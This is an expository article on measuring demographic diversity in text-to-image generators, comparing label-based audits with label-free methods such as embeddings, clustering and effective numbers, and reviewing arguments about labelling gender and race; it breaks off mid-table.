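# Measuring demographic diversity in image generators without labelling the people they depict

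## How the people in generated images are counted, and what diversity can mean

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The prompt "photo portrait of a CEO" names an occupation but leaves open nearly everything else, including the person's gender, age, skin tone and clothes, and the room they are in. The generator fills in these details from patterns in its training images, and since about 2022 many researchers have asked which people it depicts most often. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers on the question. Thirty-two dealt with gender, mostly in relation to occupations, and only six of the 36 looked beyond men and women.

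In most of those papers, the researchers classified the generated people and compared the share in each category. A category such as "woman" or "Black" becomes a label when a human or a classifier assigns it to one generated person. Label-free methods do not assign these categories to individual images, although categories may still enter elsewhere, such as in the prompts. "Photo portrait of a Latinx woman at work" is an identity prompt because it names a gender and an ethnicity, while "Photo portrait of a CEO" is a neutral prompt.

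### Why one prompt needs many images

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts that current image generators share. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. A large network then starts from random noise and works step by step towards an image that fits those numbers, usually in a compressed format to save computation. A decoder expands the compressed result into a full picture. The starting noise depends on a number called the seed. Repeating a prompt with the same seed and settings gives the same picture, but changing the seed gives a new one, perhaps of a different person.

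A prompt corresponds to a distribution of possible images, and an auditor only has a sample from it. One picture of a male CEO is very weak evidence of bias, since a generator that drew women half the time would produce such a picture half the time. Nine pictures are better but still weak evidence, because a perfectly even generator would split them seven to two or more unevenly about 18 per cent of the time. The standard error of the estimated share of women is 17 percentage points with nine images and 5 points with a hundred.

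The nine earlier audits listed by Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* used anywhere from 6 to 10,000 images per prompt. Mucher, Pham and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 150 prompts on each of three generators, 45,000 in total. Every image requires a full run of the generator, and testing different settings multiplies the number of runs. One such setting is the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that demographic representation can change with the guidance scale, and testing this directly takes a separate run for every combination of prompt, scale and seed.

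An auditor has to sample generated images because their demographic shares can differ from those in the training data. Smith and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Seshadri and colleagues in which about 10 per cent of the people generated for the prompt "engineer" were women, compared with 25 per cent in the training images.

Auditing a commercial product is more complicated because the auditor samples a whole system rather than the generator alone. OpenAI's *DALL-E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a system that rewrote some prompts before generation to add details of gender and race, so an audit of it measured the rewriting and the image generation together. OpenAI's newer products also refuse some requests and block some finished images, so the auditor's sample lacks whatever the filters removed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) gives rates of unsafe output for sexual content,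 hate, violence and other policy areas, but no count of which groups the system depicts, so outsiders who want that count have to make it themselves.

### A label-based audit: DALL-Eval

*DALL-EVAL* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2022; revised 2023) is an early example of the usual way of counting. It tested minDALL-E, Karlo and Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 252 prompts and generated nine images for each prompt. The prompts combined each of 83 professions with "a man", "a woman" and "a person", as in "a person who works as a nurse", and three more prompts named no profession.

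To label gender, they asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, "the person looks like a male or a female?" and recorded its answer. To label skin tone, they located the face, estimated the lighting to separate it from the skin's own colour, and matched the result to the nearest of the ten shades on the Monk Skin Tone scale.

The score was the mean absolute deviation from a uniform distribution:

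$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |p_i - \bar{p}|$$

Here $N$ is the number of categories, $p_i$ is the share of images in category $i$, and $\bar{p}$ is the equal share, 0.5 for two genders and 0.1 for ten skin tones. Seven men and two women give shares of 0.78 and 0.22 and a MAD of 0.28. MAD ranges from 0 to 0.5 for gender but only from 0 to 0.18 for skin tone, so the two columns of results are not comparable.

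The average gender scores were 0.20 for minDALL-E, 0.35 for Karlo and 0.36 for Stable Diffusion. Karlo and Stable Diffusion produced nine men out of nine for "engineer" and nine women out of nine for "library assistant". All three generators scored about 0.17 on skin tone, close to the maximum, because nearly all the people they generated had skin tones near the middle of the scale.

Karlo's gender MAD is 0.35, but it would have been about 0.11 if computed on the pooled images, which leaned only mildly male. The score is higher because each profession is scored separately, so the all-male engineers cannot cancel out the all-female library assistants. This is the right approach for detecting stereotypes, but it inflates scores when samples are small. With nine images per profession, a generator with no gender skew would score about 0.14 on average through chance alone. A good part of minDALL-E's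 0.20 may therefore be noise, but the other two generators' scores are too high for chance to explain.

Studies since then have used different labellers, but the counting has stayed much the same. Cordero, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had human reviewers sort 2,800 DALL-E 3 images by gender and race. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) takes its labels from FairFace, a face classifier, and calculates group frequencies only from the images in which the software detected a face. Mucher and colleagues sent each picture to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and instructed it to return exactly one of five racial or ethnic categories.

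### Encoders, captions and clusters

Label-free methods use most of the same tools, but in a different way. The main tool is the encoder, a trained network that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. An embedding may have several hundred entries, and a single entry seldom means anything that a person could name, but similar inputs are meant to get similar embeddings. CLIP, a widely used encoder, has one half for images and another for text. Its developers trained the two halves together on pictures with captions, so a picture and a fitting caption should get similar embeddings.

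An auditor compares two embeddings with a similarity function, which scores how alike two images are. This is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the lists' lengths. A cosine of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. For example, the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3).

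The score depends on which encoder produced the embeddings. Mucher and colleagues used CLIP for a picture's overall appearance, style and composition, and a separate face encoder for face shape. In one of their examples, the face embeddings of the generator's "person from Oakland" and "person from Queens" had a cosine similarity of 0.84.

Using embeddings does not in itself make a method label-free. If an auditor embeds the phrases "a man" and "a woman" and records which one lies closer to a given picture, the auditor has labelled the person in it. *GLEaN* (2026), a study of how people react to composite portraits and to tables of statistics, includes gender classifications made from CLIP cosines. A label-free method can use the same cosines only if the auditor does not assign each picture to the closer phrase.

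Two other kinds of model produce text about a picture. Captioning models describe it, and visual question answering models answer questions about it. Their output depends on how the question is phrased. "Male or female?" forces a label. A request to describe the picture may produce "a person at a desk with two monitors", which doesn't mention gender, or "a smiling businesswoman", which does even though the request didn't ask for it. These models also have technical limits. Wan and colleagues mention a study in which BLIP-2 failed at classifying gender in pictures with several people.

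Clustering sorts embeddings into groups of near neighbours. In a common version, the auditor chooses a number of clusters and the program places that many centres among the embeddings. It assigns each image to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its images, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Each cluster then counts as one region of the space of possible depictions. The program doesn't name the regions. One person looking through a region's pictures might say it holds mostly older men in suits, while another might describe the same pictures by their lighting. A person usually chooses the number of regions too, and a different number can lead to different conclusions about the same images.

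### Entropy and the effective number

Once images fall into types, whether these are labels or regions, an auditor can summarise how evenly they spread. Shannon entropy does this with the formula

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of type $i$. Entropy is zero when every image belongs to one type and highest when all types are equally common. It is awkward to read, though. Strictly it measures uncertainty, in units of bits or nats, as *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains, and few people have a feeling for what 0.33 nats of CEOs would look like.

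Ecologists solved this by taking the exponential, $D = e^H$, which turns entropy into an effective number: how many equally common, wholly distinct types would give the same diversity. Four equally common types have an entropy of ln 4, about 1.386, and the exponential of that is 4. Now take two types that split 90 to 10. The entropy is

$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325$$

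and its exponential is about 1.38. A set with 90 men and 10 women is, by this measure, much nearer to one type than to two. Ratios make sense too: going from two equally common types to four doubles the effective number.

The exponential of entropy is one member of a family, the Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give rare types. Two other members follow from the formulas in *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026). One is the number of types present, which is 2 for the 90/10 split, and the other is the inverse of the summed squares of the shares, which is 1.22. A generator that draws one woman in a thousand images scores the same on the number of types as one that draws five hundred, which is a good reason not to use that measure alone.

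An effective number depends on the list of types. Fifty men and fifty women, counted as two types, have an effective number of 2. If the auditor splits the women into twenty-five younger and twenty-five older ones, the number rises to 2.83 without a change to any image. The number also doesn't show which group is larger, since ninety women and ten men give the same 1.38 as ninety men and ten women. Hill numbers also treat all types as equally different from one another, a limitation that *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) highlights. Two regions that hold nearly the same pictures therefore count as two full types. The Vendi Score addresses this problem by computing an effective number from the pairwise similarities within a set, without being given any categories.

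### Three senses of diversity

So far, "diversity" has meant whatever the formula measured. Researchers use the word for at least three different things, and a generator can do well on one and badly on another.

The broadest meaning of diversity is visible variety, which covers any difference between images, including faces, clothes, furniture, camera angle and colour. Group presence is narrower and concerns whether socially relevant groups appear in the set at all, or in more than token numbers. Agreement with a target is how closely the groups' shares match a distribution the auditor chose beforehand.

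Mitchell, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection*, drew the best-known distinction between heterogeneity and diversity. They define heterogeneity as variety in any characteristic, and diversity as variety in the representation of people with respect to differences of social power, such as gender and race. They were writing about systems that pick a subset from a larger pool, such as an image search, but the distinction applies easily to image generators. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, cite it and say that they use "diversity" for what Mitchell and colleagues call heterogeneity. *Designing Data* (2023) notes that the two words have long been used interchangeably. Readers should therefore check which of the two an image generator's "diversity score" measures before drawing any conclusion about people.

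Mitchell and colleagues treat group presence and agreement with a target together. For each attribute, such as "woman", the auditor sets a lower and an upper bound on its share, and a presence score records how well the set of images meets them. In the simplest version, the score is 1 if the share reaches the lower bound and 0 otherwise. The diversity score is the minimum, maximum or average of the presence scores over all attributes. They define greater diversity as a closer match to a target distribution, so most of the moral judgement lies in choosing the bounds. Presence and agreement with a target are still worth distinguishing, because a set of a hundred CEOs that includes five women shows both genders but misses an equal split by 45 percentage points.

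Smith and colleagues found that audits mainly use one of two targets. Some use equal shares of each group, whatever the real-world proportions, and others use workforce or census statistics. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which the images came within five per cent of US workforce figures for only 8 of 43 occupations. They also object that most audits report a distance from some ideal without saying how small a distance would be acceptable. Mucher and colleagues also compared images with census figures, but they decline to call demographic accuracy the right goal. Five per cent of US lawyers are Black, for example, and they leave it to schools and public bodies to decide whether a generator should reproduce that figure or depict a more equal profession.

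A generator can score well against one target and badly against another. Suppose that an occupation is 90 per cent male and a generator draws men and women equally often. Its effective number of genders is 2, the highest possible, and its deviation from equal shares is zero, but it does badly against the workforce figures. Mucher and colleagues compare distributions like these using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them and runs from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Here the distance is 0.4. Effective numbers reward evenness, so they suit an equal-shares target, but they can rise as the images move further from a census target.

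Counting groups also doesn't show how a picture portrays the people in it. Mitchell and colleagues present a set of images of construction workers of several genders. The men stand on realistic modern building sites, while the women and others appear in nostalgic historical scenes or as toys or clip art. They also point out that a set of Black men and white women can meet targets for both race and gender without including any Black women.

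### Identical men in varied rooms

Suppose that the prompt "photo portrait of a CEO" returns a hundred pictures of what looks like the same grey-haired white man in the same suit. He stands in twenty kinds of room, such as a library, a factory floor and a glass office, with five pictures in each.

The set has an effective number of 20 when sorted by room, but 1 when sorted by either gender or ethnicity. Visible variety is therefore high, while group presence is as low as it can be. How closely the set agrees with a target depends on which target is chosen. Its distance from equal gender shares is 0.5, the maximum, but if 70 per cent of real CEOs were men, its distance from the workforce figures would be 0.3.

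The result of a label-free method would depend on the encoder. If a set of images showed nearly the same face in different rooms, embeddings of the whole picture would vary with the room, and the set would look fairly diverse. Embeddings of the face alone would nearly coincide. Neither result is an error, so even without labelling any images, somebody has to decide that faces matter here and wallpaper does not, which is a human judgement about what diversity is for.

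Labels can also miss a lack of variety within each group. If a generator produced fifty copies of one man's face and fifty copies of one woman's, an audit by labels would find no gender skew because the gender shares would be equal. A face encoder would reveal that the hundred pictures show only two faces.

A similar split appears in real data. Of the three generators that Mucher and colleagues tested, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was the most diverse by range of skin tones but the least diverse by image similarity, with an average CLIP cosine of 0.61, against 0.59 for Imagen 4 Fast and 0.50 for Flux Schnell. Its racial shares were also the furthest from the census, at an average distance of 0.45, against 0.31 for each of the others. The prompts specified an ID-style photo of one person against a clean background, so varied rooms could not have inflated the measured diversity, though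 they could with looser prompts.

### Four families of label-free method

Methods that try to avoid labels differ in what they compare. Some generate reference images from identity prompts, cluster their embeddings into regions, and check which regions the images from a neutral prompt fall into. Others measure distances between images, either to see whether the pictures for "CEO" are closer to those for "a man" or "a woman", or to compare how similar the images within each group are to one another (within-group homogeneity). A third approach has a model describe each picture in open-ended text and counts the words that appear more often for one prompt than for another. A fourth scores how dissimilar the images in a single set are, without reference to any group.

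## The case for avoiding labels, and the objections

Counting labelled people is simple and the results are easy to read, so researchers need a good reason to give it up. The best-known reasons come from Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, who compared images of occupations with images from identity prompts and wanted to measure diversity without identity labels. Critics of face datasets have supplied others. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

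1. A generated person has never identified with a gender or ethnicity, so no label can be correct.
2. Nobody can read a person's identity off their appearance.
3. A fixed list of categories leaves some people out, and models trained on labelled data take over the list.
4. People vary continuously, and a label discards that variation.

The conclusion is that researchers should measure diversity without labels.

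Only premise 1 is specific to synthetic people. The others also apply to photographs, and researchers were already using them to criticise face datasets before 2022. Premises 1 and 2 are also in tension, because a labeller can get a person's identity wrong only if the person has one, and according to premise 1 a generated person does not.

### Whether a generated person has a gender or race

Luccioni and colleagues note that self-identification is becoming the standard for datasets about people. A researcher can in principle ask a real person in a photograph how they identify, but nobody can ask a generated person. In the abstract of the first version of their paper, from March 2023, Luccioni and colleagues added that fictive humans do not "belong to socially-constructed groups". They left this out of the abstract in the version for the NeurIPS conference later that year, and claimed only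 that such figures have no inherent gender or ethnicity.

Sparrow's *Do robots have race?* gives some reason to doubt the claim they left out. It treats race as a social relation, which depends on people recognising someone as a member of a racialised group. On that view, a robot has a race if people treat it as having one, even though it has no genes or ancestors. One example is Rastus, a robot that Westinghouse toured across the United States in the 1930s. Westinghouse gave it black rubber skin and cotton overalls to resemble a racist stereotype of a Black sharecropper, and a newspaper caption of the time described it as Black.

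Sparrow's account doesn't transfer completely to pictures, because he also takes having a race to include recognising oneself as a member of the group, which a picture can't do. Premise 1 shows that no label records a true identity, but an auditor only needs to know what a picture depicts, and a label can be right or wrong about that. For example, a drawing in a children's book can depict a girl although no girl posed for it, and a reader who called her a boy would have misread the drawing. Luccioni and colleagues accept something close to this, since they write that viewers interpret features of generated figures as social markers.

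In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise. They separate the question of whether predicting gender is legitimate from whether measurements that use the prediction are valid. They call a prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and a measurement valid if it supports the claims researchers base on it.

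Gender labels are arguably easier to defend for generated people than for people in photographs. A generated person has no gender identity, so a label can't misgender them, and perceived gender is the only gender to measure. Dong and Wang still don't consider the labels harmless, because using them reinforces gender norms and makes gender prediction seem normal.

### Appearance, and who perceives it

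Even researchers who label images often accept premise 2. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) acknowledges that judging gender or racial identity from looks alone is "inherently impossible". Three annotators therefore labelled the perceived gender and race in each video by majority vote, and they could choose "Other" or "Can't answer". *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labels people in a large set of training images, also uses perceived gender but warns that such labels can misgender real people.

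Perceived appearance is arguably the right thing to measure, because harm often depends on how people are perceived. Dong and Wang point out that a nonbinary person may still get catcalled if a harasser takes them for a woman. With generated images, the harm falls on viewers and on real people who resemble those depicted. Mucher and colleagues imagine a schoolgirl who asks for a picture of a lawyer and keeps getting white men. They also cite a 2025 study by Sim and colleagues in which exposure to biased AI outputs increased people's implicit bias.

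The word "perceived" does not specify whose perception is meant. Mucher and colleagues checked their classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by having two members of their own team label 300 randomly chosen images. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.786 between the two humans and averaged 0.715 between a human and Gemini. For the Hispanic category, a related statistic for several raters was only 0.463, and 59 per cent of the disagreements were over whether a face was Hispanic or White.

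Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, warn that very high agreement on racial labels might only show that the labellers share a stereotype. They found that classifiers trained on different face datasets were most likely to agree about a person labelled White if that person was blond. Software can also pick up cues that people would ignore. Dong and Wang cite a 2023 study by Meister and colleagues in which background colours helped to predict gender even after the person was removed from the picture. An auditor who uses perceived labels therefore has to check that they roughly match what the intended audience would see.

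### Who falls outside the categories

Lists of categories leave people out. Mucher and colleagues used White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino and Other. They put Native Americans and Pacific Islanders in "Other", partly because general-purpose classifiers are less reliable for those groups. Khan and Fu examined a common scheme of East Asian, South Asian, White and Black. It has no category for indigenous Americans or people of mixed race, and it is unclear where people from the Middle East or North Africa belong. Other people have a category but fit it badly. People from northeast India are South Asian by geography, but some may look East Asian to a labeller.

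Adding a category doesn't always help. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), a vision-language model labelled about 5.7 million figures with "nonbinary" among its options. It chose that label 332 times, or about once in 17,000. The count doesn't show whether the generators almost never drew people who look nonbinary or the labelling model almost never recognised them. The LAION-400M study covers only men and women, partly because visual cues are generally inadequate for recognising nonbinary people, a problem that adding more perceived categories can't solve.

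Khan and Fu also give direct evidence that categories pass into later systems. They trained classifiers on four face datasets with nominally the same racial categories, then compared the classifiers' labels for the same faces. The classifiers had learned substantially different versions of the categories, and some ethnic groups fell outside the category they nominally belonged to because they did not fit its stereotype. An audit that takes its labels from a face classifier therefore adopts the racial categories as that classifier's training dataset represents them.

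Giving up categories also has a drawback, because nobody can then say who is missing. Mucher and colleagues' classifier labelled only 172 of Imagen 4 Fast's 15,000 images as Black. The generator also under-represented Black people relative to the census for every prompt where their census share was above 5 per cent. A score for overall variety might have indicated a problem, but it couldn't have identified the group affected.

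Luccioni and colleagues face the same difficulty in the March 2023 version of their paper. They assume that a generator's images should be diverse "with regard to the social attributes", and that changing the profession in a prompt shouldn't change how those attributes are distributed. The attributes are gender and ethnicity, so the identity prompts still use those categories.

### Variation within a category

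Luccioni and colleagues describe race and gender as spectra along which people place themselves, and a label reduces a person's position to a yes or no. If a classifier gives each of 100 androgynous faces a 60 per cent probability of being a man, an auditor who records the more likely label for each face reports that all of them are men, while an auditor who averages the probabilities reports 60 per cent.

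Dong and Wang recommend working with the probabilities, because studies have found that this brings estimates closer to self-reported data. This approach only works if the probabilities are accurate, and generated faces have no self-reports to check them against. The closest substitute would be the share of viewers who see a given face as a man's.

Another remedy is to measure variation within each label. Mucher and colleagues scored skin lightness from 0 (darkest) to 100 (lightest). Images classified as Black averaged 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen 4 Fast. Lighting and shadows can distort these scores, but a gap of more than 16 points is large. A count by race alone would have missed it. An average lightness for all the images would not have revealed it either, because lighter-skinned Black people and a larger number of white people both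 raise the average.

### Whether measuring without labels follows

The premises are good reasons not to treat a label as a fact about someone or to rely on labels alone. They show that researchers should measure diversity without labels only if we also assume that label-free methods avoid the same problems.

Dong and Wang think that the clusters used by Luccioni and colleagues avoid some implications of direct classification, but that avoiding gender prediction completely is probably impossible. Dong and Wang's definition of gender prediction includes treating membership of a cluster, or a proxy such as hair length, as a substitute for gender. By this definition, an auditor who sorts embeddings into regions and then reports that most CEOs fall in the "masculine" one has still predicted gender.

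They instead propose a practical test, under which researchers should predict gender only when this helps to counter discrimination in a way that other reasonable methods can't. By this test, a label-free method has to detect the bias in question well enough to make labelling people unnecessary, but it can still use categories. This may be possible for only some biases.

### Benthall and Haynes on racial categories

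*Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) raises a similar problem, drawing on the history of race in the United States, where officials used unstable categories to rank people. In 1922, for example, the Supreme Court denied citizenship to a Japanese man because he was not Caucasian. A year later it denied citizenship to an Indian man who counted as Caucasian but not as white. The paper describes a cycle in which society assigns people to racial categories and sorts them into different neighbourhoods, schools and jobs. This leads to unequal outcomes, which seem to confirm the categories.

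Designers of systems that make decisions about people, such as software that predicts reoffending, face a dilemma. If they ignore race, the system will reproduce existing inequality and nobody will measure it, but if they use racial statistics, they reify race by treating a political classification as a natural property of a person.

Benthall and Haynes propose to detect segregation first, using unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labelled examples. A common measure of segregation is the total variation distance between the distributions of white and Black residents across districts, which requires everyone's race at the outset. Their alternative starts with a list of features for each person that are relevant to physical appearance, social class and national origin, and works as follows:

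1. The program adds up the lists of everyone in a district and rescales the total, which gives each district a profile.
2. It finds the first principal component, the combination of features along which the profiles differ most. If districts differ mainly in skin colour and income, those features get the most weight.
3. It scores each person on that component and uses a threshold to divide people into groups.

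A second version uses pairs of socially connected people in place of districts. Fairness methods can then use the resulting groups instead of racial categories.

These groups could change as segregation changes, and they might reveal discrimination that no official category covers. However, Benthall and Haynes had not implemented or tested the design, and they suggest checking it by comparing its results with people's racial labels. The design still assigns every person to a group.

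Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, agree with much of this analysis of the problem but not with the proposed solution. They argue that race has real social effects, so replacing it with something race-like "sidesteps the problem". Groups inferred from housing patterns may not make sense in schools or courts. People will also interpret the new groups as races, as customers of genetic testing companies do with ancestry results despite researchers' warnings.

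The proposal is even harder to apply to generated images. A generated CEO has no address, income, ancestors or friends, so there is no segregation to detect. An auditor could treat prompts as districts and look for the features that best separate pictures of CEOs from pictures of nurses, but the main difference might well be suits and hospital uniforms. Even if it were gender, the original reason for using the method wouldn't apply. Benthall and Haynes look for differences between districts because segregation harms the people who live in them, and a prompt doesn't harm the figures in the pictures it produces.

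Two of their other ideas apply better to generated images. They point out that users can assign race to people based on looks, dress and context even when a system does not, and people view generated images in the same way. They also recommend recording who made each racial classification in a dataset, when and in what circumstances. For a generated face, this would show that "Black" is one labeller's judgement rather than a fact about the person depicted.

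### Classification for investigation in US law

Mucher and colleagues defend the legality of classifying faces by race in an audit. They cite *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional", a ruling that might make a school district worry that such an audit is unlawful. Mucher and colleagues argue that the constitutional prohibition concerns classifying people to distribute benefits or burdens, such as university places, and that classifying them for an investigation is different. US law already accepts testing for discrimination in housing and employment, and New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools.

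The distinction seems reasonable, since labelling a generated face doesn't give anyone a university place or take one away. But their precedents concern people and online platforms rather than image generators, and they acknowledge a legal risk when racial classifications determine whether a product complies with a rule. A school district that bought only generators whose images met certain racial percentages would be using the labels for more than investigation. They add that if a public body required companies to meet such percentages, this could also be compelled speech.

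Auditors also need to classify generated images to compare them with the census, because the census reports people by category. Embeddings alone can't show what share of the generated lawyers are Black. Mucher and colleagues accept that a generated face has no true race, and any quirks in how the classifier labels faces carry over into the comparison. For example, Gemini labelled more images as Hispanic than either human reviewer did, which makes the reported distances from the census less accurate.

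## Grouping images by comparison with identity prompts

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni and colleagues sorted reference images from identity prompts into regions and checked which regions the pictures of CEOs, nurses and other workers fell into. The study covers DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 2, so its results describe generators from 2022. The March 2023 version of the paper mainly reports results for 12 and 48 regions, and the NeurIPS version for 24. The regions are numbered separately in each clustering, so region 4, the largest with both 12 and 24 regions, is a different region in each.

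### Building the regions

The identity prompts follow the pattern "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work". The gender options are "man", "woman", "non-binary person" and "person", which leaves gender open. The ethnicity is either one of 16 names, such as "Latinx" and "Pacific Islander", or left blank, which makes 4 × 17 = 68 prompts. Each of the three generators produces ten images per prompt, giving 680 images per generator and 2,040 in total. The words "at work" give these pictures the kind of background that pictures of professions often have.

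Luccioni and colleagues then computed an embedding for each image using BLIP, a predecessor of the BLIP-2 model in DALL-Eval. They gave BLIP the image with the question "What word best describes this person's appearance?", averaged the vectors it computed for the words of the question given that image, and rescaled the average to length 1. Because the question is about the person, the embedding should depend more on the person than on the room. This is meant to prevent the problem of identical men in varied rooms.

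To form the regions, they used Ward's method, which starts with every image as its own cluster and keeps merging pairs of clusters. At each step it picks the pair whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between the images and the centres of their clusters. For clusters $A$ and $B$, the addition is

$$\Delta = \frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B}\,\lVert c_A - c_B \rVert^2$$

where $n$ is the number of images in a cluster and $c$ is its centre. If the centres are a distance $d$ apart, merging two single images adds $0.5d^2$, while merging two clusters of 50 images adds $25d^2$. Ward's method therefore tends to absorb small clusters early and to produce clusters of fairly similar size. In the March version, Luccioni and colleagues evened out the sizes further by merging the smallest clusters into their nearest neighbours until 12, 24 or 48 remained.

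The profession images play no part in forming the regions and are assigned to them afterwards. The March version used 150 occupations, each on its own and with each of 20 adjectives such as "compassionate" and "stubborn", which gives 3,150 prompts and 31,500 images per generator. According to the study's demonstration page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the program multiplies each image's embedding by the centre of every region and assigns the image to the region with the highest product.

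### Diversity as spread across regions

Luccioni and colleagues measured diversity as the entropy of the images' distribution across regions. The table gives their results for the BLIP embeddings, with the effective number of regions in brackets.

| Generator | Identity prompts, 12 regions | Professions, 12 regions | Identity prompts, 48 regions | Professions, 48 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.40 (10.6) | 2.30 (4.9) | 4.95 (30.9) | 4.09 (17.0) |
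| Stable Diffusion 2 | 3.43 (10.8) | 1.86 (3.6) | 4.90 (29.9) | 3.64 (12.5) |
| DALL-E 2 | 3.35 (10.2) | 1.36 (2.6) | 4.85 (28.8) | 3.07 (8.4) |

The entropies must be in bits (base-2 logarithms) rather than nats (natural logarithms). The identity images score up to 4.95, which is above the maximum for 48 regions in nats (ln 48, or 3.87) but below the maximum in bits (5.58). Recomputing DALL-E 2's entropy from its published shares of the 12 regions also gives about 1.35 bits, close to the reported 1.36. The effective number of regions is therefore $2^H$ rather than $e^H$. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose entropy for professions is 2.30, this gives about five of the 12 regions, whereas $e^{2.30}$ would give about 10.

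Identity prompts scored high partly because their images formed the regions and merging evened out the regions' sizes. Still, the scores show that the three generators could produce a similar range of people when the prompt named an identity. When it didn't, the range measured with 12 regions shrank by more than half for all three, and most for DALL-E 2.

The profession images were concentrated in one region, which contains mainly images from prompts with "White", "Caucasian" or no ethnicity, and with "man" or no gender. With 12 regions, it received 47.1 per cent of Stable Diffusion 1.4's profession images, 58.2 per cent of Stable Diffusion 2's and 74.0 per cent of DALL-E 2's. The region whose prompts mostly named Black women received 3.9, 4.7 and 0.1 per cent. For "CEO" and "director", over 97 per cent of DALL-E 2's images fell into the white men's region, although women make up 29.1 and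 39.6 per cent of those professions in the United States.

The adjectives also made a difference. Across all three generators, 54.2 per cent of the images for "compassionate" workers fell into regions where "man" was the most common gender word, compared with 78.4 per cent of those for "unreasonable" workers.

The entropy has to be read together with which regions the images fall into. "Maid" was one of the more diverse professions, at 2.10 bits or about 4.3 effective regions, but none of its images fell into the white men's region. "Machinist" scored 0.26 bits, or 1.2 effective regions, and 97 per cent of its images fell into that region.

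### BLIP, CLIP and the two "Latinx woman" regions

Luccioni and colleagues also tried CLIP, and compared it with BLIP by how closely images with the same identity words clustered. They describe the score as an average entropy across clusters, where lower is better. It seems to measure how widely the images from one identity prompt scatter across regions, since it rises with the number of regions. With 12, 24 and 48 regions, BLIP scored 1.10, 1.49 and 1.98, and CLIP scored 1.3, 1.6 and 2.15. If these values are also in bits, a typical prompt's images spread over the equivalent of 2.1 of the 12 regions with BLIP and 2.5 with CLIP.

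They chose BLIP for this reason. That was sensible for the purpose, but it means they judged the encoders by the identity words. The choice also affects the results. With CLIP and 12 regions, the profession images spread over 5.4, 4.4 and 3.9 effective regions, so DALL-E 2 still comes last but by a much smaller margin.

In two of the 48 regions produced from the BLIP embeddings, "woman" was the most common gender word and "Latinx" the most common ethnicity, though "Latinx" tied with "Multiracial" in one of them. The people in these two regions differ in skin tone and hair type, but a single label for Latina women would have grouped them together.

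However, regions can also separate the generators from one another. The March version gives each generator's share of every region, and DALL-E 2 contributed almost nothing to the two "Latinx woman" regions. Most of a third region's images also came from prompts for Latina women, and nearly all of these were DALL-E 2's. White men and white women show the same pattern:

| Most common prompt words | Regions with few DALL-E 2 images | Region with mostly DALL-E 2 images |
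|---|---|---|
| Latina women | 13 (2.0%) and 16 (6.8%) | 33 (96.7%) |
| White men | 4 (8.5%) | 7 (85.5%) |
| White women | 29 (none) | 46 (90.9%) |

The percentages are DALL-E 2's share of each region's images, and the numbers come from the 48-region clustering. The generators may have depicted these groups differently, or the embeddings may have picked up each generator's photographic style. We can't tell which from the shares, so if two generators' profession images fall into different regions, the generators didn't necessarily depict different groups of people.

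### Comparing 24 regions with the US workforce

The NeurIPS version uses 24 regions and connects them more closely to groups of people. The largest region received 40.1 per cent of all profession images. In the identity prompts behind that region, the most common gender phrases were "person", which leaves gender unspecified, and "man", and the most common ethnicity phrases were "Caucasian" and "White". The next largest region, where the most common phrases were "woman" and "White", received 12.6 per cent.

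To compare the generators with labour statistics, Luccioni and colleagues used the most frequent prompt words in each region to decide which demographic groups it counted towards. A region counted towards "woman" if that word was among its top two gender phrases, and towards "Black" if that word was among its top four ethnicity phrases. They then ranked 146 professions by the share of women among US workers, divided them into five groups of 29 or 30, and compared that share with the share of images in the "woman" regions. They repeated the ranking and comparison for Black workers and the "Black" regions. All figures below are percentages.

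| Fifth of professions | Women, US | SD 1.4 | SD 2 | DALL-E 2 | Black, US | SD 1.4 | SD 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
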